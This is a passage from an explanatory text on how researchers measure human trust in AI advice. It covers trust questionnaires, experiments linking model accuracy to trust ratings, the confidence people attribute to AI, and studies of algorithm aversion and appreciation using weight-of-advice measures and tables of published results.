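There are fewer newer scales than the number of studies would suggest. When Scharowski and colleagues published their validation, they knew of no validated trust questionnaire designed for AI. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes a scale built on Lee and See's model and tested on consumer products. The best version had 14 statements in two groups for people who hadn't yet used a product, and 11 statements in three groups, which reflected Lee and See's model, for people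 who had. If using a product changes what people mean by trust, a rise in the score between the first day and the thirtieth is hard to interpret, because the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

Many researchers ask one question, such as "How much do you trust this AI?", instead of using a questionnaire. It takes seconds, and participants can answer it after every task. But with only one answer, the researcher can't average out a careless reply or tell whether the person was thinking of the AI's competence or its intentions. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single questions, though they used one to check how risky each video seemed.

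### What a 5 out of 7 stands for

These are the average scores for the videos, all on scales from 1 to 7. The last column comes from a second questionnaire about trust in the particular situation, with separate versions for chatbots and cars.

| Video | Trust (checklist) | Distrust (checklist) | Situational trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, every answer right | 4.57 | 2.31 | 5.49 |
| Chatbot, absurd answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 2.27 |
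| Car, no failure | 4.10 | 2.90 | 4.58 |
| Car, seems not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 | 1.52 |

The checklist clearly separates a good performance from a terrible one, but it can't show whether a score of 4.57 is too little trust in a chatbot that made no mistakes. After watching the same video, the same people gave that chatbot 5.49 on the other questionnaire, and neither score is wrong.

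Dividing a trust score by seven doesn't show how accurate a person expects the AI to be. Someone who ticks 5 hasn't predicted that the AI will be right 71% of the time, because nobody has defined 1 as "never right" or 7 as "always right". On a question with two options, even an AI that guesses at random would be right about half the time.

Even a perfect questionnaire would have this problem, because both definitions of trust include the person's vulnerability. Trust should therefore fall when more is at stake, even if the AI is as accurate as before. Ana might sensibly give the same AI a 6 for a $50 invoice and a 3 for a $500,000 one. So no single score is right for an AI with 80% accuracy, and an average rating alone can't show that people trust AI too much.

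### Whether ratings follow accuracy

Ratings can still be useful for comparisons. If people who have seen an accurate AI rate their trust in it higher than other people do for a less accurate one, then accuracy affects trust, even if it is unclear what a particular rating means. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the best-known test of this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, using three experiments with almost 3,800 people recruited online.

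The experiments followed the judge–advisor design. In each of 40 trials, a participant read a profile of someone who had been on a real speed date, including that person's ratings of the date, and predicted whether that person would want to see the date again. After the first 20 trials, participants learned their own score and the model's. At the end, they rated how much they had trusted the model in each half, from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it").

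The first experiment, with 1,994 people, varied the model's *stated* accuracy. The instructions gave it as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of past dates, or didn't mention it. The researchers had trained four models with those accuracies and chose dates on which all four made the same prediction, so everyone saw identical predictions, which were right on 16 of the first 20 dates. The differences in stated accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings for the first half and less than 1% for the second, after people had seen the model's score. Switching to the model's answer followed much the same pattern. In the first half, people who read 90% or 95% switched more often than the rest, but people who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Offering some people 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

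The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the accuracy they observed. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, and its predictions for the last 20 were the same for everyone. People's trust ratings for the last 20 depended on the accuracy they had observed, whether they had read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate. The stated accuracy also affected their ratings.

In the second experiment (757 people), stated accuracy stopped mattering in one case, when participants saw the model get only 11 out of 20 right (55%). Those who had read "60%" and those who had read "90%" then gave similar ratings. That is sensible, because a score of 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 34% to 74%, which includes 60% but not 90%. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with about 58% to 92%, which is too wide a range to settle much. Yet people in the first experiment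 gave the stated figure little weight after seeing 16 out of 20. They may have made too much of a small sample, or they may have reasoned that a test on other people's dates was weak evidence about accuracy on these ones.

Yin and colleagues also looked at why individuals changed how much they trusted the model. The data were consistent with people comparing the model's score with their own and trusting it more if it outscored them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A good benchmark for reliance requires a similar comparison.

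Participants rated how much they had trusted the AI during the first half only after finishing the second, so the "before" rating relies on memory and may have been influenced by the score they had seen since. This flaw doesn't affect the records of switching, which show a similar effect and so make the ratings more believable.

Other researchers have found trust ratings that didn't follow accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people watched an image detector whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, and some of them also corrected its mistakes. Those who made corrections trusted it less. The change in accuracy had no detectable effect on trust, although people were more likely to agree that the system was updating correctly when its accuracy rose than when it stayed the same. A sample of 150 would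 usually miss an effect as small as the one Yin and colleagues found in the second half of their study, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that ordinary differences in accuracy change trust ratings only a little.

Larger differences in accuracy are easier to detect. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 3%, 76% or 97% of the time, with explanations of varying quality. It measured behaviour, specifically how far people moved toward the classifier's answer and away from the truth. People moved further toward a more accurate classifier than toward a less accurate one, regardless of the quality of either one's explanations.

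### Asking for a percentage instead

A researcher can avoid the problem with a trust rating of 5 out of 7 by asking Ana, "Of the next 100 invoices, how many will the AI get right?" If she says 90 and the AI gets 80 right, she has overestimated its accuracy by 10 percentage points. The researcher can also ask Ana the same question about her own accuracy.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, collected both kinds of answer from 1,224 people doing the speed-dating task. After each prediction, participants rated from 0 to 1 how likely the model was to be right, and at the end they gave the usual trust rating from 1 to 10. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%), and the range of the confidence scores shown next to its predictions (0.5 to 0.8 for some people, 0.8 to 1 for others).

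Different things affected people's trust ratings and their estimates of the model's chance of being right. Before people had seen the model's score, and among those whose model was right 55% of the time, higher confidence scores raised the estimate by 7.2 percentage points, but there was no evidence that they raised the trust rating. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the estimate by only 2.7 points, but raised the trust rating by about a third of a standard deviation. If researchers had collected only trust ratings, they would have concluded that confidence scores don't affect what people believe about the model.

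The percentages can also show that people misjudged the model's accuracy, which the ratings can't. People who saw high confidence scores and people who saw low ones judged the same predictions, so the model was equally accurate for both groups. Their average estimates differed by 7 points, so at least one group's average must have been wrong.

Percentages have drawbacks too. Participants gave their estimates just after making a final choice, and the form reminded them that doubting the model meant doubting that choice (or, if they had disagreed with the model, that trusting it did). Some may have been justifying their decision. Some people also seem to have trouble with percentages. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. In one version, people read that the machine's accuracy was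 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options, yet they followed the machine more often than when they had no figure. Restating the accuracy as a frequency removed almost all of the effect.

An estimate of accuracy also leaves out much of what trust covers. Ana could believe that an AI is right on 95% of invoices and still not trust it, because all its mistakes favour one supplier. Researchers should ask for a percentage to find out whether people overestimate an AI's accuracy, but they still need the checklist, or something like it, to find out whether people suspect its maker's motives.

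### Cues that make an AI seem confident

Most AI systems don't show a confidence score beside each answer, so people infer one. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how they do this. In the first, 113 people looked at pairs of black-and-white noise patches and said which patch had faint stripes hidden in it. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident it seemed in each choice. The researchers introduced the agent as another participant in some blocks and as a robot in others. Both agents' choices and speeds came from the record of the same earlier participant.

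People rated an agent as more confident when it answered faster and when it was right (55 on average, against 45 when it was wrong). An easier question also raised the rating, but only if the answer was right. These are good cues for people, who do tend to be surer when they answer quickly and correctly. Participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person, although the two performed identically, and the gap appeared in most of the later experiments:

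| What people watched | AI's apparent confidence | Person's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding stripes, both at human speed | 54 | 46 |
| Finding stripes, both at a fast, even speed | 64 | 52 |
| The same, with the AI called a "computer algorithm" | 57 | 48 |
| Naming the country with the larger (or smaller) population | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

At the end, participants answered one question about how much they would trust each agent if they were working together. Although the two agents were equally accurate, participants rated the AI as more trustworthy in every experiment except the one about emotions. The correlation between how confident an agent seemed and how much participants trusted it was modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4, so other factors explained most of the variation in trust.

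Colombatto and Fleming think the gap comes from beliefs people already hold about what machines do well, and their last experiment supports this. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. Both algorithms then switched to 65% accuracy, and the feedback stopped. People still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident (59 against 55) and more trustworthy.

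The researchers call the general pattern an illusion of confidence, which is fair for the confidence ratings. It is less clear that the trust ratings were mistaken. People in the last experiment got no feedback, so they had little reason to drop a belief based on 44 earlier trials. In the earlier experiments, they had to judge by eye whether the robot was better than the person, and a machine might well be better at finding faint stripes. Their ratings of the robot fell as they watched, as they would if people started with a reasonable guess and revised it as evidence slowly accumulated.

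Speed is a more worrying cue because a person who answers quickly usually finds the question easy, but a chatbot's speed also depends on the length of the answer, how busy the servers are and how much computing its developer allows. People may also interpret a chatbot's speed differently from a person's. According to NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, brief delays can make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and more useful. Researchers comparing trust in two AI systems should therefore record how fast each one responds, because a difference in the ratings may come from the timing.

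## Letting people choose between an AI and a person: algorithm aversion

Researchers who study algorithm aversion usually ask people to choose between an algorithm's answers and a person's, then pay them according to how accurate the chosen answers are. A mistaken choice can therefore lower their earnings, unlike a mistaken trust rating. Choosing the person is evidence of aversion only if the algorithm is at least as accurate, so researchers have to establish that first.

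### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected 20 comparisons between statistical formulas and professional judgement, on questions such as how well students would do and whether prisoners would break parole. According to *Models*, the experts were more accurate in at most one. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychiatry. The formula was more accurate in 63, the expert in 8, and 65 were ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

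Many of these formulas only add up a few facts with fixed weights, so they give an exam score the same weight for every applicant, which a tired admissions officer may not. The ties also matter, because under the strict definition someone who overrules a formula that predicts as well as she does counts as averse, even though her predictions are no worse.

Experts have a better case for trusting their own judgment over a formula when they have information the formula lacks. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (1993) proposes that the relative accuracy of the two depends on how much contextual information is available and whether both have it. If Ana knows that a supplier moved offices last week, she may be right to overrule an AI that flags the new address. The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion remove this complication by giving the person and the algorithm the same information.

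### Seeing the model's mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people to find out when people turn down a better algorithm. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's eventual class percentile, from 0 to 100, on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made the same prediction from the same facts. The researchers told participants that the model was sophisticated and that thoughtful analysts had built it.

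The experiment ran like this:

1. The researchers split people at random into four groups. One group skipped the practice round. The others went through 15 applicants and learned each one's true percentile. Of these, one group made its own forecasts, one saw the model's, and one did both.
2. Everyone learned that 10 official forecasts would follow, each worth $1 if it landed within 5 percentiles of the truth.
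3. Each person chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all 10.
4. Everyone made the 10 forecasts anyway, without feedback, and then answered questions about both forecasters.

The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all 206 people saw both forecasters, but the bonus rules varied. In Studies 3a and 3b (410 and 1,036 people, online), participants estimated where each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Study 4 (354 people) repeated Study 1, but the human forecaster was an earlier participant instead of the person choosing.

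The model forecast better than people in every group of every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about business students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own.

The table shows how many people bet on the model in Study 1 and in Study 3b, the largest study. The counts come from *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which recalculated them from the original data.

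| What people had seen before choosing | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model's forecasts lowered its share of the bets by 40 percentage points in Study 1 and by 14 in Study 3b. The drops in Studies 3a and 4 were also significant. People's choices did not detectably change when they saw their own mistakes. The researchers ran Study 3b as a larger repeat of Study 3a because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, so the 40-point drop is a favourable case.

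The best-known result is that people who saw both forecasters were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though it beat the human in the practice round for 610 of 741 of them (83%) across the five studies. They may not have noticed that the model was better. The 83% comes from the researchers' calculation of each forecaster's average error, whereas people got their feedback one case at a time. In Study 1 the average gap was only 3.5 percentiles, and both forecasters typically missed by more than 20, so the gap would have been easy to overlook. The researchers' test statistics also imply that the model won for only 61 of the 90 people in that group, and that the other 29 had seen themselves do at least as well as the model.

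This objection doesn't account for all of the effect. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only people for whom the model had won, seeing both forecasters still lowered the share who chose the model in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but the difference was no longer significant in Study 3a. Displaying both total scores may help people notice a better forecaster, as it seemed to in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments.

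### Equal confidence, unequal bets

After choosing, people rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot"). In Study 1, those who had seen both gave nearly equal ratings to the model (2.63) and themselves (2.66). If confidence determined the choice, about half would have bet on the model, but only 23% did. In Study 3b, the group that had seen both was more confident in the model (3.36 against 2.90), but only 42% bet on it.

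Dietvorst and colleagues then compared people who had the same difference between their confidence in the model and their confidence in the human. Most of those who were equally confident in both bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. People generally chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human.

A 5-point scale can hide small differences, so two people who both answer "3 and 3" may not feel the same way. People also rated their confidence after betting. Those who had bet on themselves had a reason to report high confidence in themselves, so the ratings may understate how often people bet against their own beliefs.

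Another explanation is that people like to bet on themselves. Someone who thinks the two forecasters are equally good expects to lose nothing by picking herself. Two results support this. More people bet on the model in Study 4, where the alternative was a stranger instead of themselves, than in Study 1, although comparing across experiments is risky. And in Study 2, people who earned their dollar for landing within 20 percentiles instead of 5 were less likely to choose the model than people under the other payment rules. The easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67), while their confidence in the model was about the same as other people's.

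In such an experiment, the share of people choosing the human therefore reflects both dislike of the algorithm and attachment to their own work. Offering a choice between the algorithm and another person removes the effect of that attachment.

### Whether the loss of confidence was justified

Seeing a forecaster make mistakes is a good reason to have less confidence in it. If Ana thinks an AI gets 95 out of 100 invoices right and then watches it get only 12 out of 20 right, she should lower her estimate. To judge whether she lowers it too much, we need to know what she expected, what she saw, what she believes now and how accurate the AI is. Dietvorst and colleagues collected most of this information. In Study 1 they asked people how often each forecaster would land within 5 percentiles of the truth, and we can infer the real figures from the average bonuses.

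| Group in Study 1 | Expected hits, model | Expected hits, themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Saw neither | 47% | 37% |
| Saw their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Saw the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Saw both | 37% | 32% |
| Real figure in the official round | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen nothing expected the model to hit its target more than twice as often as it did. The outcomes were close to unpredictable. If applicants were spread evenly across the percentiles, someone who guessed 50 every time would miss by about 25 percentile points on average. The model missed by 22 in the official round, and participants by about 27.

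People were right to lose confidence in the model, but they didn't lose enough. Even the most pessimistic group expected 28%, when the correct figure was 18%.

Confidence in people fell more slowly than confidence in the model. One way to compare the two is to treat each starting belief as if it came from a number of forecasts the person had already watched, then add the 15 from the practice round. People who saw the model lowered their estimate of its hit rate from 47% to 28% after it hit about 18% of the time, which implies a starting belief worth about 9 forecasts. People who saw their own forecasts went from 37% to 27% after hitting about 14%, which implies a starting belief worth about 20. The same calculation for Study 4 gives about 19 for the model and 41 for the other person. These figures are rough because they use hit rates from the official round in place of the practice round,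 but in both studies people gave up their view of the model about twice as readily as their view of the human.

That fits the researchers' claim that people are quicker to lose confidence in an algorithm. It doesn't by itself show that the loss is excessive, because people may have had reasons to excuse human mistakes. In the studies that asked, participants rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this should hold early mistakes against a model more than against a person. But the belief was a poor guide here, because the official round gave no feedback to learn from, and people's average error in it was about the same as in practice.

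The people who saw only the model made a different mistake, which was to expect to do better than it (33% against 28%), although it had the same facts, plus data on hundreds of past students. Its errors were evidence that the task was hard for anyone, but these people expected only slightly less of themselves than people who had seen nothing.

The people who saw both had no such excuse. They expected the model's hit rate to be 5 percentage points higher than their own, and it was actually 4 points higher. Yet 77% of them bet on their own forecasts. If they already believed that the model was better when they chose, their mistake was not acting on that belief. But the researchers asked for the estimates after the official round, in which people saw the model's forecasts beside their own, so people may have thought less of the model when they were choosing.

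In Study 3b, seeing the model's mistakes made people more accurate about how often it was perfect but less accurate about its typical error. The model ranked 6 of the 50 states perfectly. People who had seen nothing expected 30, and those who had seen both expected 16. The model was off by 4.3 ranks on average. People who had seen nothing expected 5.1, and those who had seen both expected 6.5.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the experiments show that seeing the model's record caused people to choose it less often, and that this cost them money on average. The evidence is weaker for the claim that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes "the same mistake". No group saw a human and a model make the same mistakes. The model's mistakes were smaller, people expected more of it at the start, and most participants were comparing it with themselves.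 A direct test would show two groups the same forecasts and errors, labelled as a human's for one group and an algorithm's for the other.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

Participants in the 2015 studies had to rely on either the model or themselves for every forecast. Someone who wanted to follow the model on eight applicants and overrule it on two could not, and if she chose her own forecasts, the researchers counted her as rejecting the model completely.

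*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change some of its forecasts. In the first study, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. They were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but saw none of its forecasts before choosing whether to use it. When they could not change the forecasts, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

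The second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Move each by up to 5 | 71% |
| Move each by up to 10 | 71% |

This is better evidence than the 2015 studies provided that something besides accuracy drives the choice. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can't reduce an average error of 17.5 by much, so anyone who rejects the model for being inaccurate should reject both versions. About a fifth of participants accepted only one. People who could move forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by just 1.3 on average.

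In the third study, 818 people made 10 forecasts by an assigned method, learned how they had done, and then picked a method for 10 more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some form, even though the feedback had shown them that it made mistakes. People who chose to adjust the model within 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, about the same as people who left the model alone (18.2). Those who chose to adjust it freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so part of the difference may reflect who chose what. But people who were offered the limited adjustment also did better overall than people offered the free one, and that comparison doesn't depend on what each person picked.

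The researchers present adjustment as a way to overcome algorithm aversion, but one of their extra studies suggests a broader description. In that study, they told people that the forecasts of either a model or an earlier participant were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between those forecasts and their own.

| Whose forecasts people could use | No adjustment allowed | Adjustment of up to 5 allowed |
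|---|---|---|
| An earlier participant's | 21% | 41% |
| The model's | 46% | 69% |

Being able to adjust the forecasts raised acceptance by about as much for a person's forecasts as for a model's. When the stated error was the same, people were more than twice as likely to accept a model's unadjusted forecasts as a person's, so by that comparison they preferred the algorithm. They most resisted handing the decision to either a person or a model.

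In an all-or-nothing choice, people also have to commit before they see any particular answer, whereas chatbot users usually read an answer before deciding whether to follow it. Someone who turns down a forecaster in advance may still follow its advice after reading it, as many of Jones and colleagues' participants did with a chatbot they doubted.

### When an erratic forecaster looks better

In 2020, Dietvorst and Bharti offered another explanation, that people have *diminishing sensitivity* to forecasting error. Going from no error to an error of 5 bothers them more than going from 30 to 35, so they tolerate a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes very wrong.

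Suppose Ana's displeasure at a mistake equals the square root of its size. An AI that is always off by 16 causes a displeasure of 4. A colleague who is exactly right half the time and off by 36 the other half has an average error of 18 but causes an average displeasure of 3. Ana prefers the colleague even though he is less accurate on average. This preference should matter most where outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best possible algorithm will rarely make a near-perfect forecast there.

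Ana is choosing badly if an estimate that is off by 36 does more than twice the damage of one that is off by 16, but she is choosing well if only a near-exact answer is useful to her. In the first 2015 study, only near-exact forecasts earned a bonus, so a forecast that missed by 6 percentiles earned nothing, the same as one that missed by 60. Under that rule it would be reasonable to prefer an erratic forecaster. In those experiments, however, the model also hit the target more often than people did, so even people who cared only about near-exact answers should have chosen it.

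A preference for near-perfect answers also doesn't explain the whole effect of seeing the model make mistakes. In Study 3b, every group thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. Among people who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. This 8-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap among all participants, so the number of perfect forecasts people expected may account for some of the effect.

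### Replications and a test with equal mistakes

The two recalculations of the 2015 results matched the published figures, which rules out arithmetic mistakes but doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way. *Replication report resources*, a set of teaching notes, describes a 2021 replication of Study 3b by Jung and Seiter, which found a drop of about the same size, 14 percentage points. According to the notes, a further replication with 250 people in each group would have a 99% chance of detecting an effect that large. Because Jung and Seiter repeated the same task, their result is stronger evidence that the effect is real than that it extends to other decisions.

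In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 participants manage flood protection for a city and predict a river's water level ten times, in a judge–advisor design. About half read that their adviser was an algorithm and the rest that it was a human expert, but both groups received the same advice. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

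Across Leffrang and colleagues' experiment, people moved 40% of the way to the algorithm's forecast and 31% of the way to the expert's. After the first round, the weight they gave the algorithm's advice grew faster than the weight they gave the expert's. The researchers had expected people to turn away from the algorithm more sharply than from the expert at that point, but the data didn't confirm this.

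This isn't a clear failure to replicate the 2015 result. With groups of 42 and 45 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size. It also measured how far people moved toward advice they were shown, not whose forecasts they would bet on in advance. The mistakes in the two studies also call for different responses. The flood adviser made one large mistake at the start, and the screen showed its average error over the previous 34 periods, so people could reasonably treat the mistake as bad luck. The business-school model made large errors throughout the practice round, and nothing in its record suggested that it would improve.

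People may also forgive an algorithm if they can see it learning. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues in which people relied more on an algorithm's advice after watching it improve. The models in the 2015 studies never changed, which matched what participants already believed about models.

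## Measuring how far people move towards advice: algorithm appreciation

A bet on one of two forecasters is all or nothing, but someone who has read a piece of advice can follow it part of the way. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

Suppose Ana thinks a repair should have cost $400, an AI suggests $500, and she settles on $450. She has moved $50 across a gap of $100, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

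The formula includes the first answer because people can end up near the advice without following it. If Ben starts at $490 and stays there, his final answer is closer to the AI's than Ana's is, but his weight of advice is 0. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used the weight of advice in one of its experiments for this reason.

### Where the ratio fails

When the gap is small, dividing by it makes the weight swing widely with small changes in the final answer. If Ana's first answer is $495, a final answer of $505 gives a weight of 2, and a final answer of $490 gives −1. The same $15 difference between final answers would change her weight by only 0.15 if she had started at $400. If her first answer is $500, the weight is undefined because the gap is zero.

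Researchers therefore discard or trim some answers, and their rules differ. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* discarded trials in which the first answer matched the advice, which happened in 2.6% of guesses about people's ages. It also discarded weights below −1.3 or above 1.3. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* used absolute distances, which ignore the direction of movement, and changed every weight above 1 to 1. With absolute distances, if Ana starts at $400, sees the AI's estimate of $500 and drops to $350, she gets a weight of 0.5, the same as for moving halfway to the AI's estimate.

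Trimming matters little if few answers need it, and the sleep researchers put the share of weights above 1 in earlier work at about 6%. But *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that 26% of its weights fell below 0 or above 1, probably because people answered on a continuous scale and many recommendations were close to their first answers. After trimming, the data showed peaks at 0 and 1, as if many people had ignored the advice or copied it exactly, but almost all of those peaks came from the trimming.

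Trimming can also shift the average. Suppose three people ignore the advice, but their second answers vary slightly, giving weights of −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The average is correctly 0. If the researcher changes the −0.4 to 0, the average becomes 0.13, and it looks as if the three people took some of the advice. Reporting the average with and without trimming shows readers whether it shifted.

### What an average weight can hide

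An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way to the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it and the other six ignored it. The two cases differ in accuracy. In the earlier repair example, a person's typical error is 10, the AI's is 6, and their errors are unrelated. If everyone moves 40% of the way, the typical error is 6.5. If 40% adopt the AI's estimate and 60% keep their own, it is 8.6. A histogram of the weights would show which case occurred.

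The method of averaging also matters. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game in which 69 students played city managers and predicted, for instance, how many people would apply for a municipal grant. They then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant, or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, and no real AI or expert took part. Liu and Sinchaisri summarised the students' answers in two ways.

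| Label on the advice | One weight fitted to all rounds | Each person's average weight, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI ranks first by one method and last by the other. The fitted weight counts a round more heavily the further the first answer was from the advice. If a student moves 2 units across a gap of 10 in one round and 70 across a gap of 100 in another, the plain average of the two weights is 0.45, but the fitted weight is 0.70 because the second round counts for much more. So the students apparently moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own forecast.

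Neither ranking is reliable. The uncertainty around each fitted weight is large (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI), and the gaps in the last column could be due to chance. Each label also came with its own tasks, in a fixed order, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks rather than the labels. Testing for algorithm appreciation requires giving people the same advice on the same task under different labels.

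### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the average of earlier participants' estimates as advice. This average came from people but was also the output of a calculation, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either people or an algorithm.

In Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the truth. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from past participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. In Experiment 1B, participants predicted the next chart position of ten songs. In Experiment 1C, participants predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger named Julia or Mike would find a possible date. Experiment 2 repeated the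 photograph task with university participants, but the human advice was described as coming from one other person.

| Experiment | People | Weight under "algorithm" | Weight under a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B: chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C: romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2: photograph again | 154, some of whom chose their adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |

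In each experiment, people moved 12 to 16 percentage points further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In Experiment 1A, their average confidence that their estimate was within 10 pounds rose from 71% to 80% after advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, but only from 71% to 75% after the same advice labelled as coming from people.

A gap of this size is large for research on advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. The word "algorithm" therefore had about as much effect as describing an adviser as high quality rather than low quality. One plausible reason is that people took the word as a sign of quality,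 since most had no other information about how good the advice was.

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of Experiment 1C. They recruited most of them through the Society for Judgment and Decision Making's mailing list or personal requests. The researchers saw the study materials, read explanations of the weight of advice measure and how people usually respond to advice, and had a better chance of winning $100 if they predicted well. On average, they expected participants to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's. Participants actually gave the algorithm's advice about 12 points more weight. Senior researchers predicted no better than graduate students.

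### Betting against oneself

In Experiment 2, a third group of participants chose whether to see advice from an algorithm or from another participant. Thirty-nine of the 52 chose the algorithm, so offering both advisers together didn't reverse the preference for the algorithm.

Experiment 3 tested whether people would also prefer the algorithm to themselves. The weight of advice can't measure this, because people can't move towards their own first answer, so Logg and colleagues had 403 people bet on an estimate instead. They used the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues and asked people whose estimate should determine their bonus, before anyone had made an estimate or seen a mistake. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

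People were most confident in the algorithm's estimates, then their own, then a stranger's. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the drop from 88% to 66% probably reflects attachment to their own estimates rather than a lower opinion of the algorithm.

### Experts who ignored everyone

Experiment 4 compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, who mostly worked for the US government and made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups did the photograph task and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a public forecasting tournament and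 was again labelled as either human or algorithmic.

The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either the algorithm or the human advice, so they weren't showing algorithm aversion. Measuring only their response to the algorithm would not have shown that they discounted both.

Logg and colleagues also report that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 for a forecast of 50%, and 2 for a fully confident forecast of the wrong outcome. Professionals and online workers were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the online workers were more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic.

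The evidence for this loss is thin, because it rests on three events, and the advice wasn't very good.

| Event | Probability in the advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 cars | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes, two days before the deadline | 1.55 |
| Britain formally begins leaving the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

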